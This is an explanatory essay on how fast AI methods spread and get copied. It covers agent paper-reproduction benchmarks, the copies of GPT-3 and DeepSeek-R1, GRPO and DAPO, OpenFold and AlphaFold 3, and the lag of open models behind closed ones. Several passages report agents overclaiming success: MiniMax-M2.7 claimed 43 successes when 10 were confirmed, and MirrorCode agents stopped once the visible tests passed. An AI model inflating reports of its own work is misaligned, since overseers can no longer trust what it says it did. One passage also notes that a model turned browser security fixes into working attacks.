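|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | Run it | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | Train the model first | 33 | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 33 | 15% |

The last row is the closest to premise 2, and even the best agent there failed on 28 of 33 papers. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the agents' most common mistake was writing the method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper, which happened in 63 of the 400 runs. Failed runs used 29% of their compute allowance on average, so running out of compute was not the problem.

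But few papers fall into that last row. Of the 687 conference papers whose releases the team could fully classify, 33% came with everything, 44% lacked only weights and 13% lacked code. Weighting the results of the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by these shares gives a success rate of about 30% for a typical paper with an experiment that outsiders could attempt. This estimate is rough because the test also excluded papers that needed a lot of compute.

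All of these percentages could already be too low for the best systems. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to a newer model's. CORE-Bench is an easier test, in which agents get the authors' code and have to run it. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, reports that scores on it rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of the test's creators declared it solved. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work, which may help explain why its scores are higher than the 41% in the first row of the table.

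### Outsiders tackle 2,226 papers in 19 days

In the summer of 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised an event in which volunteers used coding agents to reproduce papers accepted at that year's ICML. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and published 6,816 records of their work. An automated judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

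This is good evidence that outsiders with agents can get many new methods running within days. It doesn't show how long after publication that happens, because the 19 days began with the event, after the papers had been accepted. Participants may also have used the authors' code where it existed, so the event didn't test whether they could work from the descriptions alone.

The 12% is lower than the rates in RECLAIM, but the standard was much harder. The organisers extracted about 16 claims per paper, whereas Salunkhe and colleagues asked for one result at the smallest useful scale. Many participants probably also had little compute. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the first 750 people to join and apply could get $20 each in computing credit, which doesn't pay for much training.

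More worryingly, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, about one in nine. When two groups with working code disagree about whether a claim holds, at least one has made a mistake, used different settings or tested too little, and more programming won't necessarily reveal which.

### Why copying a program is easier than reproducing a finding

The same agent may do very well at porting a program to another language and badly at reproducing a paper. In a port, the old program supplies the right answers. The programmer can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs one function at a time, so when they differ, she knows roughly where to look.

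A paper may give readers only a final score to check their code against. Suppose it leaves ten yes-or-no choices unstated, such as whether to remove duplicates from the data, and each training run takes four hours. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so if readers can only test all ten choices together, trying every combination would take 4,096 hours, or about 171 days. If a working program lets them check each choice separately, they need only ten checks, most of which would take seconds. The attack on SIKE was also fast because it could check parts of the secret key separately.

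A real programmer would try the most likely choices first, so she'd rarely need anything close to 1,024 runs. But even with the right choices, she might miss the published score, because training involves chance and her hardware may behave differently. In 76 of the 400 RECLAIM runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human attempts to compare these with, so they couldn't tell how many of the misses were caused by the agent.

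Ready-made tests have their own weakness, because agents tend to stop as soon as the tests pass. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MirrorCode, a test in which an agent rebuilds a whole program without seeing its code but can run the original any number of times. Agents submitted 97.4% of their attempts before using half of their allowance, typically once the tests they could see had passed. If those tests don't cover some rare input, the new program may handle it wrongly without anyone noticing until a user runs into it.

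### Whether AI agents replace the scarce programmer

If AI agents can write the code, an organisation may no longer need to find someone with the right skills and a few free weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering. He is less sure about research, and a 2026 experiment suggests he is right to distinguish the two.

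In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credit. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

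The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, much like those of the original authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on with the same approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second experiment on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had a similar outcome.

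Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. More importantly for premise 2, the agents had to find a method for themselves, which a programmer working from a published paper doesn't have to do, so the rejections don't show that agents can't implement a known method. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the main remaining obstacle, at least in projects of this size, is judging whether an experiment answers the question, rather than writing code.

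The RECLAIM agents had trouble judging their own work, even with a published target. They claimed success in 128 runs, but the independent check confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes when 10 were confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, claiming 19 when 27 were confirmed.

Agents are cheap enough that a low success rate may not matter, provided somebody can recognise a success. The RECLAIM runs cost $12.21 each on average. If an agent had a 12% chance of implementing a method correctly and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would cost about $122 and the chance of at least one success would be:

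1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that misreads a vague sentence once will probably misread it again, and no number of attempts will recover a setting nobody can guess. But for something like the SIKE attack, where a recovered key proves the program works, an attacker could run many agents and keep whichever program succeeds. A hospital that wants to use a new diagnostic model has no such instant check, so it would have ten programs that all run and might not know which, if any, is right.

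## Computing power and the copying of GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1

Most of the papers in those tests needed little compute. But for a large language model, one full attempt at copying it can cost millions of dollars, so premise 4, that the users already own suitable machines, is much less likely to hold.

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and 23 months passed before anyone released a roughly equal model that outsiders could download. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the training method behind its R1 model in January 2025. About two months later, another team using that method beat DeepSeek's own result on a mid-sized model. This was much easier than matching GPT-3, because the team was copying only a training method and could apply it to a model that another company had already paid to train.

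### The 23 months after GPT-3

GPT-3 learned to write by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. OpenAI published the model's design and training settings but withheld the weights, so customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's online service. Ben Cottier traced who caught up and when in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a similar design and at least 10²³ arithmetic operations of training, and the other two were clearly weaker.

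DeepMind was the fastest and had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. But it didn't publish a paper on Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI's. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and he thought it had waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself. Cottier counted it as equally good because its accuracy averaged about 2% lower across 14 tests, just within his threshold. In January 2023 he added that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall, so a true equal may have taken longer than 23 months. Researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands could get access.

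### What a copy of GPT-3 cost

The table gives Cottier's estimates, with his 90% confidence ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including trials and failed runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

A common rule of thumb shows why the bill was so high. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens:

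6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, which can do up to 125 trillion operations a second but reportedly averaged only 21% of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 380 years to train the model. Meta used the newer A100, which can do up to 312 trillion operations a second, and reported averaging 47% of that. One A100 at that rate would finish the same training in about 68 years. The two chips cost about the same to rent, so anyone who waited for the A100 could train such a model far more cheaply.

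Cottier ranked compute as the biggest obstacle, followed by the need for people who knew how to train models of this size. He estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. Data and ideas were not serious bottlenecks. Gathering GPT-3's raw text would have cost about $660,000, which is small compared with the cost of compute.

A larger compute budget could make up for some lack of skill. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven AI laboratories could have copied GPT-3 in 2022 on a total compute budget of about $2 million, because they could train efficiently on their own machines and would waste few runs. With about $10 million, a team could afford more mistakes, and four people with two years' relevant experience between them might have been enough.

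EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, also set out to copy GPT-3. It had skilled volunteers, but the compute a company donated was not nearly enough. In early 2022 it finished a model with 20 billion weights that performed significantly worse than GPT-3. Cottier guessed that the lack of ready-made training code had delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. By that estimate, having the code on the day of publication would have shortened the 23 months before Meta's copy by only about 2%.

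Other kinds of AI have spread faster than GPT-3. Smaller organisations soon matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, with programs such as Stable Diffusion. When a reader raised this, Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and ran on chips up to six times as efficient, so training it might have been 36 times cheaper. If he is right, this faster spread supports his ranking of the obstacles. But many of his figures are rough, as he acknowledged, and some of his ranges span a factor of ten.

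### Companies that could have copied GPT-3 sooner

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and machines to build something like GPT-3, but Cottier concluded that they had not recognized how useful such models were or that making them larger would reliably improve them. His best guess is that OpenAI's demonstration of this sped up both companies' work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

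Even then, they had little reason to make an exact copy. Researchers get more credit for a new result than for repeating an old one, and companies want a better or different product. DeepMind made Gopher larger than GPT-3, and developers in South Korea and China trained models in their own languages. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models before Meta's, but none was an explicit copy or had widely available weights. So the 23-month wait was partly because few organisations wanted to make a copy and give it away.

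According to Cottier, Meta took about 78 days to go from starting its copy of GPT-3 to having a trained model, and published four months later. Meta therefore started roughly 500 days into the 700 between OpenAI's paper and its own. If it had started when OpenAI's paper came out and worked at the same pace, it could have published in under seven months. But it would have had to train on older chips at several times the cost, and without some of the free software for large training runs that appeared in 2021. These dates don't show how much of the 500 days Meta spent waiting for cheaper compute and how much it spent on other things.

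Compute was clearly the main constraint on groups like EleutherAI. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a state body. Among these few companies, how far a rival lagged could depend mostly on when its managers decided the idea was worth the money.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

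A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a way to train one without worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek started with V3, a large language model it had already trained, and a collection of problems whose answers a program could check. It trained a model called R1-Zero with this method alone.

In each round, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to the same problem. A program scored them by fixed rules. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the code on a set of tests. A solution also earned credit for keeping its working and its answer in separate, marked sections. DeepSeek then adjusted the model's weights to make solutions that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

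The size of each adjustment depends on the group-relative advantage, which measures how far a solution's score is from the average of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of solution *i*, and the standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model writes only four solutions, which end in 408, 398, 418 and 308. If we ignore the credit for layout, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are:

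- correct solution: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73
- each wrong solution: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58

Training makes every step of the correct solution more likely, including useful habits such as checking the multiplication backwards. If three of the four solutions had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success on a hard problem therefore influences the model more than another success on an easy one. If all four solutions score the same, none has an advantage, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

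DeepSeek's paper credits the formula to earlier work by Shao and colleagues (2024), who called the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older method, PPO, usually needs a second model to predict how well each solution will do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which simplifies training and takes less compute.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for US school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the finished product, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations, further rounds of training, and models trained to score qualities such as helpfulness that no simple rule can check.

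A programmer could write the core of GRPO in an afternoon, but running it at DeepSeek's scale took a lot of computing power. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, generating 16 solutions to each of 32 problems at every step. That comes to about 5.3 million solutions, some of which could be as long as 65,536 tokens.

### Two months to match DeepSeek's score

DeepSeek had also tried its method on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba lets anyone download. The trained model scored 47% on the AIME. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained the same model with a plain version of GRPO, and it scored only 30%. *DAPO*, published on 17 March 2025, describes how they closed the gap.

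They eventually reached 50% by adding five changes one at a time:

| Version | What the change does | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Ignore cut-off solutions | Stops marking good working as wrong because it ran out of space | 36% |
| Raise the upper limit on changes | Lets unlikely words become likely faster | 38% |
| Penalise excess length gradually | Discourages rambling without a sudden penalty | 41% |
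| Count every token equally | Gives long solutions their full weight in training | 42% |
| Skip problems with identical results | Uses only problems where some solutions succeed and others fail | 50% |

Some of the faults were easy to miss. GRPO limits how much a token's probability can change in one round, so that one lucky solution doesn't change the model too much. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to about 1.2%. At that rate it would take 22 rounds to reach 50%. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28%, which cuts this to 16 rounds. Under the old limit, the model had quickly begun writing nearly identical solutions, which left it few new approaches to learn from.

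The largest gain came from skipping problems on which the model got every solution right or every solution wrong. Suppose it solves a problem 95% of the time. The chance that all 16 solutions are correct is:

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44%

The model would therefore learn nothing from nearly half of such problems, and the waste grows as the model improves. A reader could work this out from the formula for the advantage, but the program runs without errors, so a programmer may not notice the waste until the score stops rising.

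The table can't show how much each change would help on its own, because the researchers added each one to those above it, and the gains might differ in another order. The 2024 AIME also has only 30 problems, so the final lead of three points over DeepSeek equals about one problem, although the researchers ran the test 32 times and averaged the results. They needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek but may have used more than half the compute, because their program generated extra solutions and discarded some.

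*DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek may have left out critical details, and cites seven other efforts that ran into similar trouble. That doesn't prove that DeepSeek used the same five changes to get from 30% to 47%. The current version of DeepSeek's paper does give a limit on changes to the model, which it sets at 10 and calls crucial. The plain version that *DAPO* tried first had a limit of 0.2. The two papers write the formula differently, so the numbers may not be directly comparable, but both teams found that too tight a limit hurts.

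This is a more successful test of premise 2 than most of those involving machine-learning papers. The team had the formula, a suitable model to start from and a known score to aim for. It also had enough compute to keep experimenting, which few readers of DeepSeek's paper had. The next team had an easier start, because *DAPO* released its code and 17,000 problems with answers that a program could check.

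### Rediscovering the method behind o1

DeepSeek had no such recipe for o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and said that reinforcement learning was central to it, but *DAPO* lists OpenAI's announcement among those that concealed key technical details. Anyone who wanted to build a similar model had to work out the method themselves.

OpenAI's secrecy about o1 did not give it a long lead, since DeepSeek released R1 only four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a test of unusual machine-learning problems, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. By the same analysis, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which Meta's Llama 3 405B was the first to do.

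One reason may be that o1's release revealed the most valuable fact, that a model could learn to reason much better this way. GPT-3 had similarly shown the value of making models larger. A company can justify spending money on repeated failures if it knows an approach works, but may otherwise give up after the first. DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared, since it already had GRPO and a strong model to train. A company starting from scratch would probably have needed much longer.

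Four months is still an imperfect measure of how long rediscovery took, because DeepSeek may have started before September 2024. If OpenAI had published its method, capable open copies might have appeared in weeks.

### Copying a method, matching a model and downloading weights

"Copying R1" may refer to very different achievements. A student could use GRPO to train a tiny model on simple sums with a single graphics card. If the model's score rises, she has a working implementation, but the model won't solve competition problems. Her test might also miss faults that appear only in long solutions, or benefits that grow with scale.

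DeepSeek's own results show that a successful small copy implies little about the full model. The same general approach scored 47% with Qwen's 32 billion weights and 77.9% with the much larger V3. *DAPO* raised the score at the smaller size to 50%, still 28 points below R1-Zero, the model trained from V3.

To match R1 from scratch, a team would also need a model as good as V3. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3. DeepSeek also released V3's weights, so a team could skip that training, but it would still have to generate and score millions of long solutions.

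People could use R1 at its full ability without understanding how DeepSeek had produced it, because DeepSeek released the model's weights. It also released smaller models, trained using R1, for people with less powerful machines. For all these users, the lag from publication to a working copy was mostly the time it took to download the files and set up a computer.

Using the weights takes money and skilled labour. In 2022 Cottier estimated that renting enough compute to run BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, for one day would cost $240, and that the model could write 150 million words in that time. He thought a very good computer science graduate with some relevant training might need three months to get it working. He estimated that large-scale use, producing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year, would cost about $160,000 in compute and $250,000 in labour.

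The difference also matters for controlling who has a model, because a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

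For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been clearly better. That day's lag was the number of days between the two dates. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released on 18 November 2025. Judged strictly by those scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

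Because ECI scores have a margin of error, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it calculated at least a 5% chance that the open model was really the better one. This test is more lenient than requiring the open model to score higher, which would have lengthened the average lag to six months.

Even six months could be an underestimate. Epoch AI warned that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, and Epoch AI can include only models with enough public results.

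*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar lag for one model using a different index. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An open model that is a few months behind can therefore still score well below the best available.

This is the time until people can download a model similar in ability to a closed one, however its developers built it. It differs from the lag between publishing a method and copying it, because closed developers often don't publish their methods. It also depends on a few companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, that can afford to train large models and choose to give away the weights. If they stopped, most users would be in the position EleutherAI was in during 2022, with the skills to build such a model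 but not enough compute.

The lag does not seem to be shrinking, either. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. Its later results cover particular skills and show longer lags. In September 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page of collected findings, open models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs. In October they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

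Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in the cybersecurity comparison. In another test that month, Epoch AI gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet released as an update users could install. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

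## Data, released code and the copying of AlphaFold

Collecting the text for GPT-3 cost little compared with training the model. AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein shapes, was much cheaper to train than GPT-3, but preparing the data needed to copy it took millions of hours of computing.

DeepMind showed what AlphaFold 2 could do in late 2020 and published the method and code on 15 July 2021. A month earlier, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had released a weaker rival built using ideas from a conference talk. In June 2022 another academic group released a copy of AlphaFold 2 that anyone could retrain. Like DeepMind, both groups used protein structures that scientists had been publishing for decades.

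### What AlphaFold 2 predicts and what it learns from

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 types. The chain folds into a particular shape, which the protein needs to work. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle, and its shape includes a pocket for the iron-containing molecule that holds the oxygen. Scientists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described DeepMind's method, scientists had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

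AlphaFold 2 predicts the position of every atom in a protein except hydrogen from the order of its amino acids. It learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit their results. For each protein, standard search programs also find related sequences from many species in public databases and arrange them in a grid called a multiple sequence alignment. Each row is one protein, and each column holds the amino acids at the same position in all of them.

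The alignment contains clues about a protein's shape. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch when the protein folds. If a mutation makes the 12th one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the 80th becomes smaller. So in the surviving relatives, those two columns of the alignment tend to change together. A program that detects this pattern can infer that the two positions are probably close in the folded protein, even though they are far apart on the chain. AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and having more than 100 helped only a little.

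DeepMind also used the model's own predictions as training data, a step called self-distillation. It trained a first version, used it to predict about 350,000 structures and kept the most confident predictions. It then trained the final version from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and the rest from experiments.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet made public. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

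### RoseTTAFold, built from a conference talk

DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 in a 30-minute talk at the contest's conference in December 2020, but didn't say when other scientists would be able to use it. Baker's group had come second in the contest and decided to try DeepMind's ideas for itself. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what they knew from the conference:

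- AlphaFold 2 worked from the aligned sequences themselves, not from statistics that summarised them.
- It used attention, a technique that lets a network relate any two positions in the chain, however far apart they are.
- It processed the sequences and the distances between amino acids in two parallel tracks, and passed information back and forth between them.
- It refined the positions of the atoms directly, with a type of network that gives the same structure whichever way the protein is turned.
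- DeepMind trained all of it together, so that errors in the final positions could correct every weight in the network.

This was far less than a programmer would need to write an implementation. Baek and colleagues tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. Their two-track version was considerably better than their own contest entry. Adding a third track for positions in space improved the predictions again, and they called the result RoseTTAFold.

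On 15 May 2021, about five and a half months after the talk, RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO, a public test that checks prediction programs against new structures as researchers submit them. Over the next five weeks it beat every other program on 69 medium and hard proteins. The group released it in June, and its paper came out on the same day as DeepMind's. By then, according to the Institute for Protein Design (2021), which Baker directs, people had submitted over 4,500 proteins to the program's web server in a month.

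RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the contest's proteins. Baek and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including hardware that limited the size of the models they could try. But RoseTTAFold needed much less computing for each prediction. DeepMind had reported using several graphics processors for days on a single protein, whereas RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on a gaming graphics card after an hour and a half of searching for related sequences. This advantage ended in July, when DeepMind released code that could predict a typical protein's structure in about a minute after the search.

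As with DeepSeek and o1, a strong rival needed only months to produce something similar without the details of the leader's method. Baker's group already had one of the best prediction programs in the world, so its speed is a poor guide to how long an ordinary reader would have needed. It could also train on the public structures and check its progress against them. If DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 on a secret collection of structures, the same talk might have been much less useful.

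### Why released code wasn't enough for retraining

In July 2021 anyone could download AlphaFold 2's code and weights and use them to predict a structure, though at first only for non-commercial purposes. DeepMind didn't release the training code or the alignments it had computed for training.

Most biologists only wanted to know the shape of a particular protein. They could run AlphaFold themselves or look up one of the more than 200 million predictions that DeepMind later helped to publish. The lag from publication to use could be very short for them.

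Researchers who wanted to change the model had a harder time. To test whether AlphaFold 2 can predict a kind of shape it has never seen, a researcher has to remove every protein of that kind from the training data, retrain the model and test it on the removed proteins. The released weights can't be used for this test because the model has already learned from those proteins. DeepMind retrained AlphaFold 2 on groups of proteins that bind together, which produced the best program for predicting such groups, but for a while no one else could retrain the model.

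### OpenFold and four million hours of alignments

Mohammed AlQuraishi, Nazim Bouatta and Gustaf Ahdritz founded OpenFold in 2021 to supply the missing parts. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes the alignments the group had to rebuild. The raw sequences and search programs were public, but one careful search could take several hours. The group eventually made more than 16 million alignments, which took over four million hours of computation.

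A single processor would need more than 450 years to make the alignments. With 1,000 processors running constantly (a number assumed for illustration), the work would take about 167 days. The group then trained OpenFold on 44 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which took about 50,000 chip-hours, or roughly 47 days. Training GPT-3 on the same type of chip would take about twelve times as many chip-hours. In this example, a team that downloaded the finished alignments would cut its total computing time from 214 days to 47. A less sensitive search program could have made the alignments about ten times faster, so part of the delay came from following DeepMind's method closely.

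OpenFold released its code and the first 400,000 sets of alignments on 22 June 2022, 11 months after DeepMind's paper. Its preprint followed five months later, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The group had downloaded its sequence databases between December 2021 and January 2022 and computed most of the alignments early in 2022, so producing the alignments could account for at most about half of the 11 months.

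On 90 proteins and parts of proteins from the next contest, CASP15, OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, on a scale where 100 means that every amino acid is close to its true position. Both averages were uncertain by about five points either way, and OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half of the targets. This was much more successful than most attempts to reproduce AI papers.

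OpenFold still depended on DeepMind for some of its data. For self-distillation, it needed predicted structures for about 270,000 proteins. Training a first version just to make those predictions would have been too expensive, so the group used AlphaFold 2's released weights. Independent programmers wrote the training code, but they trained their model partly on predictions from the model they were copying. The project would have cost more if DeepMind had published only a paper.

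Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, also found gaps in DeepMind's description. When they filtered the alignments for self-distillation, they got 270,262, while DeepMind had reported 355,993 from the same database. They suspected that they had read an ambiguous step differently. Their model still matched AlphaFold 2, but they could only learn that by training it.

A more worrying problem at the time was that some training runs stalled at a very low accuracy for thousands of steps, then suddenly recovered. The group couldn't tell whether its own code or DeepMind's method was to blame. The likely cause was a cap on the size of errors during training, which DeepMind's procedure applied to every protein in 90% of the batches. Early in training nearly all the errors were above the cap, so small improvements didn't change the score and the model had little to learn from. When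 Ahdritz and colleagues instead applied the cap to about 90% of the proteins within each batch, all 15 test runs learned quickly. Of five runs with the original rule, two had learned quickly, two late and one not at all.

### How little data was enough

With a working copy, the OpenFold group could test how many structures the method needed, which nobody outside DeepMind had been able to do. The full training set included about 132,000 different experimental structures. The group trained new models on random samples of it and scored them from 0 to 1 by how well the distances between nearby atoms in their predictions matched the real ones.

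A model trained on 10,000 protein chains, or 7.6% of the data, scored over 0.81, compared with a peak of 0.83 for the full set in a comparable phase of training. A model trained on only 1,000 chains scored 0.64, slightly above the median of 0.62 that the first AlphaFold achieved in the 2018 contest after training on more than 100,000. Those two scores come from different test proteins, so the small lead isn't meaningful, but a similar score with about a hundredth of the data is still impressive.

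The variety of protein chains in the training data mattered more than their number. When Ahdritz and colleagues trained a model on about 6,400 chains covering only a tenth of the known types of fold, it did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. This suggests that a small training set can work well if it covers many different shapes, and that size may not make up for a lack of variety.

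OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 chip-hours of training, or 34 hours on the group's 44 chips. Once the alignments were public, a laboratory with similar hardware could try a new version of the model over a weekend.

Training on 1,000 chains gave the model far more to learn from than 1,000 structures, however, because each chain came with an alignment that might contain hundreds or thousands of related sequences. Ahdritz and colleagues warned that the method might not work for problems where related sequences don't provide this extra information. The briefly trained models had also not learned some rarer features of proteins. The Protein Data Bank had only 1,664 RNA structures. These experiments offer some hope that so few could be enough to train a model for RNA, but they don't establish it.

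### AlphaFold 3 and the protest over its code

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so a drug designer wants to know how the two fit together. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, built AlphaFold 3 to predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and other substances. Abramson, Adler and colleagues published the method in Nature on 8 May 2024, in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. All the scientific datasets they used were publicly available, but this time DeepMind didn't release the code or the weights. Scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit.

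The supplement did contain pseudocode, a step-by-step outline in a form close to a program. That helped people trying to build a copy but didn't let anyone check DeepMind's own program. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024). He and other scientists wrote a letter of protest to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), which more than 1,050 people endorsed. After the first 500 or so signed, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

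DeepMind withheld the code partly for commercial reasons. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science work, told Nature that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's drug business. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to give a different reason, the risk of misuse in biology, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece that criticised the decision.

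DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024, six months after the paper. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users of a molecular modelling program that they could use it only for non-commercial work and had to apply for the weights, which took two or three days. Only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, according to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind could refuse any applicant, and its terms prohibited fine-tuning (training the model further on new data).

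These terms were a nuisance for an academic who wanted to predict a few structures. They barred a drug company from using the model at all, even though its scientists could read the paper and its computers could run the program. All four premises can hold for a user who doesn't have permission to use the model.

### The open rivals

The licence limits gave other developers a reason to build their own versions, and the first came out before DeepMind released its code. The table lists the dates from Understanding AI.

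| Release | Developer | Date | Time after the AlphaFold 3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Boltz-1 | A laboratory at MIT | November 2024 | 6 months |
| AlphaFold 3's own code | DeepMind | November 2024 | 6 months |
| Boltz-2 | The Boltz team | June 2025 | 13 months |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold | October 2025 | 17 months |

ByteDance, which makes Protenix, also released a model within months by following the training details in DeepMind's paper. Withholding the code therefore did little to stop well-equipped teams from copying the method. It did more to delay validation, because outsiders could not run DeepMind's own program on a large set of proteins until November.

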